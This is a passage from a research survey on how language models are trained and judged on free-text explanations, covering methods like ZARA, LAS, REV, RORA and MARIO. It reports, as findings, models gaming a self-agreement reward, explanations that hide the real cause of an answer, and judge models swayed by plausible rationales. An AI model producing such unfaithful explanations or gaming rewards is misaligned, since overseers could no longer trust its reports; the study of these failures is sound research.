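Self-training a single model improved its answers but not its explanations. One of its explanations was "a woman can be a teacher and not be a teacher". Dual teachers improved both, and most of their advantage over self-training was in the explanations.

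The penalty for ignoring the answer made the explanations more distinct but hardly more informative, so it helped less than the fourth column suggests. Without the penalty, the dual-teacher student wrote a different explanation for every label on 78.4% of questions, and the simulator's gain was 7.6. On e-SNLI, the simulator's gain fell from 6.0 to 4.5 when the penalty was added.

Veerubhotla and colleagues call explanations that depend on the label more faithful, but the property they measured is closer to answer consistency. The rationalizer is a separate model that receives only the predictor's answer, with no information about how the predictor reached it. It can learn to argue well for that answer, and the student learns to imitate the argument.

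### ZARA: keeping the plausible rationales

Both teacher–student methods use the teacher's confidence to judge its annotations. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, brought in an outside judge. They worked with models of 200 million to 2.7 billion parameters and only 48 human-written examples at a time. The method has five steps:

1. The trainer fine-tunes a model on the 48 examples.
2. The model answers and explains 350 unlabelled questions.
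3. A handwritten template turns each result into a pair of statements, a premise and a hypothesis.
4. Three existing models for natural language inference estimate how likely it is that the premise has the right relation to the hypothesis. Their average is the plausibility score.
5. The trainer keeps results that score above a threshold (0.9 for most tasks), balances the labels, and fine-tunes the original model again on the larger set.

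The template depends on the task. Suppose the model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence and gives the rationale "you can't drive a computer". The rationale is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis, so a good rationale contradicts the sentence. For ECQA, a good rationale should instead entail the statement that the chosen option answers the question.

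ZARA needs no correct answers for the new questions, but it uses human labels indirectly because its three judges were trained on MultiNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. On e-SNLI, which is itself an inference task, the judges in effect check the answer using knowledge from a bigger dataset.

The method assumes that plausible rationales tend to come with correct answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by having people judge 350 of the largest model's rationales per task. On ComVE, the answer was correct for 97% of the plausible rationales and 79% of the others. On ECQA, the figures were 77% and 48%.

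Training on the selected results improved the largest model's accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points on all four tasks. The smallest model lost 1.9 points on ECQA. The researchers suspect that it forgot some of its earlier knowledge, but it also had only about 13 new examples left after filtering, compared with over 100 on each of the other tasks.

It is less clear that the explanations improved. The study's explanation score, which is based on similarity to human rationales, rose almost exactly in proportion to accuracy. On ComVE, for example, the largest model's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.7% and its explanation score from 81.0 to 85.9. The ratio between the two changed by less than 0.01 for every task and model size, which suggests that the models gave more correct answers but explained them about as well as before.

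Even a perfect judge of plausibility would let some errors through, since 23% of the plausible ECQA rationales accompanied wrong answers. One question asked where Danny might have been if he had a flight to catch but lingered in something designed for people to relax in. The correct answer was "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is made for humans to relax in. Readers are least likely to notice the mistakes that pass a plausibility filter, and training on those mistakes encourages the model to make more like them.

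The ECQA template also allows label leakage. A rationale that only says "the answer is couch" entails that the answer is couch, so it could score well without giving a reason. The inference models may also be flawed. On e-SNLI, human ratings varied widely among the rationales with the highest plausibility scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the inference models relied on superficial features of the text.

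### Making explanations agree across questions

ZARA judges each rationale separately, so it can miss a rationale that conflicts with the model's other answers. A model may explain that sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", then answer "no" when someone asks whether penguins can fly. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to improve what can be called cross-question consistency. Their method generates training data in two steps:

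1. GPT-4 reads a question and its explanation, then writes follow-up questions that the explanation should settle, such as "Can penguins fly?"
2. Claude 2 answers each follow-up in line with the first explanation ("all birds can fly so penguins can fly"). If the explanation doesn't settle the question, it answers "unknown".

The trainer then fine-tunes Llama 2 13B on the follow-up questions, answers and explanations. The answers do not mention the original question, so the model learns to answer the follow-up without seeing the original.

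Consistency is measured by having a language model play the user, read an explanation, and predict the answers to related questions. The score is the share of predictions that match. Training raised it from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both training and testing, which may have contributed to these gains. But consistency on reworded versions of the original questions also rose, from 73.7% to 77.1%.

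These gains depended on larger models. When Llama 2 generated all the data itself for one dataset, consistency improved by only 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### What is consistency with a false explanation worth?

The model could fix the conflict about birds by giving a narrower reason for the sparrow or by starting to say that penguins fly. The training data teach it to change its answer about penguins. Claude 2's instructions were to stick to the first explanation even if it was wrong. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, pigs can use chopsticks because omnivores can.

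This change makes the model worse for someone who wants to know about penguins, since it had the right answer before, but better for someone who wants to predict the model. A reader who sees "all birds can fly" will now correctly expect a "yes" for penguins, and will also know to watch for this error. Without consistency, the explanation for a correct answer can still mislead. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", but answers that starfish don't.

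Consistency is weaker evidence about what caused an answer. If a model applies the rule that all birds fly, its answers about birds should agree with that rule. But a model that answered "yes" to every question about animals would also agree with it.

The training made Llama 2 more consistent mainly when its first answer was correct. On the seven datasets it had not trained on, consistency improved by nearly 6% in relative terms when the first answer was correct and by about 1% when it was wrong. Average accuracy on these datasets rose from 66.5% to 68.8%, although accuracy fell by three or four points on three of them. Sometimes the explanation hardly changed, but the model's answers to related questions became more consistent with it. For example, when asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, the model cited the same release dates before and after training,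 but its consistency on related questions rose from 6% to 95%.

Later work, such as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), trains models more directly to give explanations that let a simulator predict their answers to changed questions. Training can also make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained models made confident, specific, but often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

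### How errors build up

A filter improves the data only if it keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose it keeps a share a of the right answers to some question and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

odds of a right answer after filtering = (a / b) × odds before filtering

If the retrained model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as its training data, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer again. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If the filter keeps right answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, accuracy on that question rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over three rounds. If the filter makes the same mistake as the model and keeps wrong answers 1.5 times as often, accuracy falls to 50%, 40% and 31%. Average accuracy across questions can therefore rise while the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistakes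 that the filter favours.

Without labels, a model can use its own answers to filter its training data. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. *SeRL* (2025) combines this reward with self-instruction, so neither the questions nor the answers need to come from people. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

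When a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, its explanations can stop matching those answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a three-billion-parameter model after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, it received the full reward, which didn't depend on whether the reasoning supported the answer.

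In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated self-training makes a model fail problems it could previously solve. A model's answers vary from run to run, so comparing single answers can mislead. When they gave a model the same 200 problems twice, with no training in between, it seemed to lose the ability to solve nine and gain the ability to solve six. They therefore drew 128 answers per problem. After three rounds of training, Qwen3-8B went from usually solving to usually failing 88–106 of 1,163 problems, compared with 8 for a copy that was not trained. They had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so these figures overstate ordinary forgetting. The losses occurred with STaR, which uses the correct answers, as well as with majority voting, so wrong labels cannot be the whole cause.

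### Repairing the loop

*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes better use of the model's own judgement by also training on rephrased versions of each question. The accuracy of the model's majority answers stayed stable, whereas it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Comparing answers across wordings makes the model less likely to learn mistakes that depend on how a question is phrased, but it can still learn mistakes that it makes under every wording.

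In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to improve self-training against training on true answers. They had the same model write and check solutions to puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. To make the checks more reliable, they repeated each one and discarded solutions with no clear verdict. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and 44.1% after three. Moving from easier to harder puzzles brought it to 44.8%, while training on true answers brought it to 53.3%.

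Larger models can nearly close this gap. A 12-billion-parameter version that criticized and revised its own solutions reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers. A 1-billion-parameter version barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own checks help more than they hurt. This limits self-generated data on tasks that a model can't yet do, where it would be most useful.

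Xu and colleagues found that training on a much larger model's solutions worked better than self-training on such tasks. Qwen3-8B almost never solved 22 of their competition problems. The larger model's solutions improved its results on 8 to 11 of these, while three forms of self-training improved 0 to 2. For explanations, too, the source of the training data may matter more than how it is filtered. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models to answer and explain, and removed training explanations that people would probably find unacceptable. The choice of dataset affected performance on new tasks more than the selection of examples within it.

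According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when training without labels works. Using rationales from a stronger model avoids some of the dangers of training without labels, but those rationales show how the stronger model would justify an answer. A student that learns to repeat them may explain its answers more convincingly without revealing any more about how it reached them.

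## How is it judged whether an explanation is clear and supports the answer?

Training on explanations requires a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Researchers have judged generated explanations by comparing them with human-written ones, testing whether they help a model or a person reach the answer, and asking people or models to rate them. What counts as a clear explanation depends on the method.

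### Why resemblance to a human explanation fails

The most common early score was BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in a generated text also appear in a reference text, so an explanation counts as clear if it is worded like the reference.

In the hamburger question, the human rationale for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." If a model answers "indigestion" and explains that greasy food often upsets the stomach, its explanation supports its answer but gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no words with the human rationale. If the model copied the human rationale instead, it would get a perfect score, even though that rationale supports a different answer.

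A sensible explanation for a correct answer can also score zero, as "People enjoy eating together" does for "have fun". *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) does not report BLEU because a question can have many valid rationales and BLEU correlates poorly with human judgements.

### Does the explanation help another model?

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much a rationale helps a second model, the reader, to find the correct answer. They trained one copy of T5 on questions alone and another on questions with human rationales, then compared the two:

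accuracy gain = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question only

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, replaced accuracy with probability, which gives each rationale a graded score between −1 and 1:

probability gain = p(correct answer | question, rationale) − p(correct answer | question)

If the reader model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.5 before seeing the rationale and 0.8 afterwards, the gain is +0.3. By this measure, a clear rationale is one that a particular model can use, whether or not a person could follow it. The score also depends on how hard the question is for that model. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, even the best explanation can add only 0.05.

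Both formulas use the correct answer rather than the explaining model's answer, so a low score can mean either a poor rationale or a good rationale for a wrong answer. On the three-option version of CoS-E, human rationales raised the reader's accuracy by 21.3 points, while rationales from a self-rationalizing T5 model lowered it by 6.2. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish these two cases. Simulatability avoids the problem by testing whether the reader can predict the model's own answer, right or wrong.

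### Explanations that give the answer away

Label leakage can easily raise any of these scores, and it is common even in human rationales. Hase and colleagues estimated that it occurs in about 85% of CoS-E cases and 97% of e-SNLI cases, based on how often a T5 model could name the answer from the explanation alone. When Sun and colleagues gave people the same task, the participants succeeded for 43% of CoS-E rationales and 78% of ECQA rationales. The two CoS-E figures are not directly comparable because Hase and colleagues used a version with three options per question, which makes guessing easier than the five-option version Sun and colleagues used, and because the human participants could also reply that they couldn't tell.

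An explanation that gives away the answer isn't necessarily a bad one. One CoS-E question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The rationale, that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, reveals the answer but also gives a reason for it. Another question asks what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it. The rationale that air can't stay in an object with a hole supports "full of air" without stating it. Sun and colleagues sorted CoS-E's development set along both lines:

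| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| Doesn't give it away | 4.8% | 43.7% |

Of the few rationales that added knowledge, 58% also leaked the answer. Discarding every leaking rationale would therefore remove most of the informative ones.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues kept the leaking explanations but limited their influence on the total. Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), takes four steps:

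1. A simulator predicts the model's answer three times, from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
2. If the explanation alone is enough, it goes into the leaking group. Otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group.
3. An explanation scores 1 if the simulator needed it to get the answer right, −1 if the simulator was right only without it, and 0 if it made no difference.
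4. LAS is the mean of the two groups' average scores, whatever their sizes.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 explanations leak the answer and help the simulator by 0.02 on average, while the other 10 don't leak it and hurt the simulator by 0.10. The plain average is (90 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.10) / 100 = +0.008, so the explanations seem slightly helpful. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.02 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.04. It is negative because the explanations that don't leak the answer tend to mislead the simulator.

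LAS can reveal differences that BLEU misses. Hase and colleagues trained one model to write explanations without access to its answer and another to write them after answering. The two models' BLEU scores on e-SNLI were almost identical, at 19.5 and 19.4, but their LAS scores were −15.8 and 4.3 percentage points.

LAS weights the two groups equally, so when one group is small, a few explanations can shift the score. In the example above, each non-leaking explanation counts nine times as much as a leaking one. The best model on e-SNLI had a LAS score of 6.7 with a margin of error of 4.5. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

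More seriously, an explanation can still score well by just restating the answer. If the simulator can't predict the answer from the question alone, a bare restatement scores 1 within the leaking group, the same as a real reason.

Hase and colleagues also acted as the simulator themselves on 600 items. Their leakage results correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated only weakly with T5's (0.29). Explanations that helped T5 often made no difference to the researchers, because they could already predict the answer from the question. An explanation that is clear or necessary for T5 may therefore not be so for a person.

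### Measuring what the explanation adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, dealt with restatement by making it the baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", a program writes "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer from this sentence alone and another from the sentence plus the rationale:

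REV = log p(answer | restatement, rationale) − log p(answer | restatement)

A clear explanation supplies new information that points to the answer. With natural logarithms, a rationale that raises the answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 scores +0.69. One that leaves it at 0.4 scores zero because it adds nothing to the restatement, and one that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.69.

For 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for known answers, REV's scores matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer 80% of the time. The item-level scores used to compute LAS were zero for 56% of these explanations, and the accuracy gain was zero for 60%. A zero is hard to interpret because it may only mean that the reader could already get the answer without the explanation.

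REV does not check whether the answer is right or the explanation is true. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3 with LaMDA, a Google model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had a slightly higher average REV score (0.99 against 0.92). Both models usually explained whatever answer they gave, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

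Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found a weakness in REV's baseline. Suppose the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The restatement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already shows that the answer is "True", so there is little left for an explanation to add. Their own score removes the baseline and trains the reader to ignore wording that gives the answer away:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The trainer marks the words that most influence its predictions. A small model is useful here because it tends to pick up shortcuts instead of following the reasoning.
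2. A second model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays attached. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in a copy whose correct answer is still "True".
3. The reader trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some copies but not in others.
4. RORA is the average of log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question), using the trained reader for the first term and a model that never sees rationales for the second.

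Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The human rationales are lists of relevant facts, such as "People can ride horses." Because the scales differ, the numbers are comparable only within a column:

| Rationale | Accuracy gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
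| The same facts, plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question restated with its answer | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

On yes-or-no questions, only RORA ranks the two kinds of rationale that contain facts above the two that don't, and adding the answer to a rationale barely changes its RORA score. REV gives its highest score to the answer alone. This failure may explain why REV's correlation with human judgements of individual StrategyQA explanations was only 0.05, compared with 0.36 for RORA. REV ranked the same four kinds of rationale sensibly on ECQA, where the options differ from question to question.

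RORA doesn't remove leakage completely, since the empty rationales still score above zero. Its scores also depend on the strength of the penalty in step 3, and a very strong penalty pushes them all towards zero. Like REV, it measures whether information helps predict the answer, not whether the information is true.

### What people reward when they rate explanations

Human ratings can mislead too. Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could name the answer from the explanation alone. LAS scores for individual items were hardly related to the ratings. Raters may have liked explanations that stated the conclusion plainly, whether or not they gave a good reason for it.

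Raters can notice missing reasons more easily when they are asked a more specific question. Sun and colleagues showed raters a human rationale and an explanation that only restated the question with its answer, then asked which they would use for someone who lacked the necessary background knowledge. For CoS-E, raters rejected both explanations 92% of the time. For ECQA, they preferred the human rationale in 73% of cases and the restatement in 9%.

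These ratings still depend on what people believe would help. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether explanations actually helped. People answered a question, read a model's rationale, and answered again. The researchers classed the rationale as useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, not useful if the second answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right.

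| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

The share of useful rationales is low partly because of the definition, since a rationale can't correct someone who is already right. Excluding the "unsure" cases, about a third of the StrategyQA rationales and about a fifth of the OpenBookQA rationales were useful. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

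Neither a model's accuracy on a question nor its rationale's similarity to a human one predicted usefulness well. Joshi and colleagues measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact wording, and found a correlation with usefulness of only about 0.05. The most accurate model on both datasets also had the largest share of rationales that were not useful. How well a rationale supported the model's own answer was not an important predictor either, since a strong argument for a wrong answer can mislead.

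A false explanation can still count as useful. When a model was asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, it generated a rationale in which the movement began in the late 1600s, over two centuries too early, and Capone was born in 1888. The rationale counted as useful because it led people to the correct answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether readers could apply what they had learned from the rationales to related questions. Useful rationales helped, while rationales that weren't useful sometimes led people to wrong answers. This is a more demanding test of clarity because readers can't pass it just by copying an answer.

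### Explanations on unfamiliar tasks

Yang and colleagues examined how well the ability to explain carries over to new tasks. They trained T5-Large and the open model OLMo-7B on explanations from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking set with explanations by GPT-3. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets for natural language inference, fact-checking, and finding unsupported claims in summaries. Three people judged whether each of 1,560 explanations from 13 of the models justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0.

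A few training examples were often enough. T5 scored 0.679 after training on 64 selected e-SNLI examples per class and 0.678 after training on the full dataset. OLMo's score fell from 0.643 with 128 examples per class to 0.408 with the full dataset, perhaps because it lost earlier abilities. Training on e-SNLI generally led to better explanations, while training on e-FEVER led to more accurate answers. Explanations were worst on the summary task, which has the longest source texts.

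The study also compared four automatic scores with the human ratings. The Acceptability score, from a model trained on human judgements of explanations, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.48. Themis, a general-purpose judge model, reached 0.39. Auto-J and TigerScore, two other judge models, correlated weakly with the ratings (0.12 and −0.22). The Acceptability model had an advantage on inference tasks because its training data came from SNLI, the dataset e-SNLI is based on, but it also did best on fact-checking and summaries.

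A correlation of 0.48 is too low for close comparisons. People rated OLMo's explanations slightly higher after training on all of e-FEVER than after training on 16 examples per class (0.656 against 0.631), but the Acceptability score ranked them in the opposite order (0.311 against 0.423). The human study covered only explanations for correct answers, so it can't show how well the scores work when the model is wrong.

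Yang and colleagues found that models that answered more accurately tended to have higher Acceptability scores, which suggests that they also gave better explanations. But the researchers calculated the score using the correct answer, even when the model had given another one. A coherent defence of a wrong answer would probably score badly, so the scoring method may account for part of this link.

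### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also rate explanations if given written instructions, and this is much cheaper than paying people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, though it tested judging in general, not rating explanations specifically.

There is weaker evidence that judge models agree with people about explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), no judge model's scores had a statistically significant correlation with scores from a user study. The highest correlations were about 0.5, with p-values near 0.1, which implies only about a dozen data points per comparison, so the study may have been too small to detect real agreement. The judges agreed with each other about whether explanations were coherent, but not always about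 whether they were trustworthy. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between judge models and one legal expert on 30 court documents, though the rationales were passages from the documents, not free text.

How well a judge model agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five online workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts but only 0.04 with the workers. The workers agreed well among themselves, so their ratings were not just noise. Using a larger judge model didn't close the gap. The same may apply to explanations, since specialists and ordinary readers could easily want different things from them.

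Judges can also be swayed by the explanations they read. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. They kept the image and answer the same and added an explanation that supported the answer:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
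| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

When they saw explanations, the judges became more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, without clearly getting better at telling them apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they made fewer mistakes on correct answers, which offset most of the added mistakes on wrong ones. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once it came with a plausible explanation. Generic text with no specific support for the answer didn't have this effect, so the content of the explanations mattered. However, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

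### Clear sentences, missing steps

An explanation can be easy to read and still leave out important steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore uses a judge model to score separately whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether it contains the necessary reasoning (coverage). Rewriting the text in an invented language sharply lowered legibility. Deleting an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

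*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested for missing steps by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem. The score is the weaker models' accuracy, averaged over increasingly long portions of the reasoning. It is high when each part of the reasoning helps, and low when the stronger model skips steps that only it can fill in.

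Across 12 reasoning models, those with more accurate answers tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so the trade-off is not inevitable. To check for leakage, Roytburg and colleagues also used only the text before the correct answer first appeared, and the rankings changed little.

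### Why a good score doesn't establish faithfulness

All these scores use only the text of the question, the answer, the explanation and sometimes a human reference. They don't use information about how the model reached its answer, so two models that wrote the same text after different computations would get the same score.

An explanation could do well on every measure and still be a false account of the computation. Claude's description of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 is an example. A reader model could follow it to reach 95, it adds information beyond the answer, and a human or model judge would probably approve of it.

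LAS comes closest to testing faithfulness because the simulator has to predict the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. But LAS checks an explanation only against the answer it was written to accompany. A model can produce an answer for one reason and then give a different reason that supports it equally well. Finding out whether the stated reason influenced the answer requires further evidence, such as how the answer changes when the input does.

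Some of these scores can even be higher for a false explanation than for a true one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. If the explanation states this, raters will probably decide that it doesn't justify the answer. They may give a higher rating to a convincing made-up argument, even though it hides the real reason for the answer.

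## Can automatic quality scores serve as the training reward?

A score that works for comparing explanations can still fail as a training reward, because a shortcut found in only a few explanations can appear in most of them after training. The first attempt to train on such a score already guarded against the most obvious shortcut, restating the answer.

### A game between an explainer and a simulator

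Hase and colleagues could not train directly on LAS, because it counts right and wrong predictions and so has no gradient to follow. Instead, they trained two T5 models together in a game, one that answers and explains and a simulator that predicts its answers. The trainer sometimes hides the question or the explanation so that the simulator learns to use both. The explainer's reward is

reward = α × p(model's answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(model's answer | explanation)

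The first term rewards explanations that make the answer predictable, and the second penalizes label leakage. If α is 0.5, an explanation that only states the answer gets a reward of about 0, because the simulator gives that answer a probability of about 1 with or without the question. A reason that gives the simulator a probability of 0.9 with the question, but only 0.4 without it, gets 0.25. If α is 0.8, the restatement gets 0.60 and the reason 0.64, so the penalty barely separates them.

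The game did not replace human rationales, since the explainer also kept training on them. It reduced leakage from 85.6% to 75.2% for a model that explained its CoS-E answers after giving them. Only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on e-SNLI for the model that explains without access to its answer. That score is still negative, so its explanations still misled the simulator on balance. These results come from a method that approximates the missing gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable, and in one case LAS fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

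Hase and colleagues also warn that models trained together may drift apart from people in how they use language.

A recent version of the game, from *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses several simulators. It cuts a model's reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and has three "listener" models finish it. The reward is the number of times the listeners reach the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Qwen3-14B became 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention user hints that had changed its answer, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

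Adding correctness to the same reward did not solve this. The two parts interfered with each other, and both accuracy and openness about hints often fell below the untrained model's. Training correctness separately, by supervised fine-tuning on the answer alone, worked better, with openness rising by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8. The gains largely disappeared when one randomly chosen listener was used instead of three. This fits the worry about drift, since reasoning that suits one listener may not suit others.

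### Rewarding explanations that make the correct answer likelier

The model that writes the explanations can also score them. In *S3C*, Suo, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions about images. It writes candidate explanations for each question, then answers again with each explanation in its input. The reward is the increase in the probability of the correct answer, a measure others use to evaluate rationales. Because this reward requires a known correct answer but no human explanation, they could add about 90,000 questions without explanations to a smaller set that had them.

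On the VQA-X dataset, people gave the explanations an average score of 79.2 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the best earlier model. Without the extra questions, the score was 75.9. Accuracy was 85.6%, up from 83.2% for the earlier model. The reward does not penalize leakage. However, raters found fewer explanations that failed to support the answer (18.9%, down from 22.2%), so leakage is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

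Newer methods apply this idea to long reasoning. *RLPR* (2025) rewards reasoning according to the average probability the model then gives the reference answer's tokens. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method subtracts the score the answer gets without the reasoning, so reasoning that makes no difference gets no reward. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards explanations that make a known solution more probable for a student model. A second term discourages sudden jumps to the solution by penalizing steps to which the student gives low probability, given the question and the earlier steps. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) rewards an explainer for how well its explanation helps a second module predict a human rating.

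### MARIO: four rewards together

An explanation can make the answer more probable and still be false or badly written. Ramnath and colleagues therefore combined several scores in MARIO (Multi-Reward Rationalization), a method for training T5-Large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, to write a rationale and then an answer. They took no human-written rationales from the five question datasets they used. GPT-3, prompted with a few worked examples, wrote five rationales for each training question, and they kept those that led to the correct answer. Fine-tuning on these silver rationales produced the starting model, which they then improved with four scores:

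- Plausibility is a rating from 0 to 1 by VERA, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether commonsense statements are true.
- Answer consistency is the probability gain for the correct answer, measured with two smaller T5 models.
- Diversity measures how little the rationale repeats itself. For phrases of two, three and four words, it takes the number of different phrases divided by the total number, then multiplies the three results.
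- Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For example, "The snow leopard is a cat" has a diversity of 1 because no phrase occurs twice. If the model writes the sentence twice, 6 of the 11 two-word phrases, 6 of the 10 three-word phrases and 6 of the 9 four-word phrases are distinct, so the diversity is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22.

MARIO extends Quark, an existing algorithm that replaces a numerical reward with labels for quality. Training has five steps:

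1. The model writes new rationales and answers for the training questions.
2. The trainer computes the four scores for each output.
3. For each score, the trainer sorts the outputs into bins, five for each quality score and two for correctness. Every bin has its own control token, a marker that tells the model how good the output is in that respect.
4. The outputs join a growing pool that includes the silver rationales. The model learns to produce each output from the question and the matching control tokens, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for drifting from the starting model.
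5. The loop repeats with new outputs. After training, the model receives the control tokens for the best bins and writes accordingly.

A plausible but repetitive rationale would get a high plausibility token and a low diversity token. The model can therefore learn from its poor rationales as well as its good ones, and the trainer doesn't have to merge the scores into one number. When Ramnath and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, the average result was worse on all five datasets.

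Ramnath and colleagues tried two variants. Classic MARIO uses all four sets of tokens from the start, while Additive MARIO adds them one set at a time. The order can matter, but the 24 possible orders were too many to test, so they ranked the four scores by how well the starting model already did on each, then tried going from strongest to weakest and the reverse. Classic MARIO did best on four of the five datasets, and Additive MARIO did best on the other, StrategyQA.

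### What MARIO improved

The table compares the starting model with the better MARIO variant. For each question, three people who knew the correct answer compared the two models' rationales. The last column gives the share of questions where most of them preferred only MARIO's rationale.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Plausibility | Answer consistency | Preferred MARIO's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
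| StrategyQA | 57.64 → 65.07 | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.15% |
| QuaRel | 76.99 → 79.89 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65 → 66.06 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.49% |
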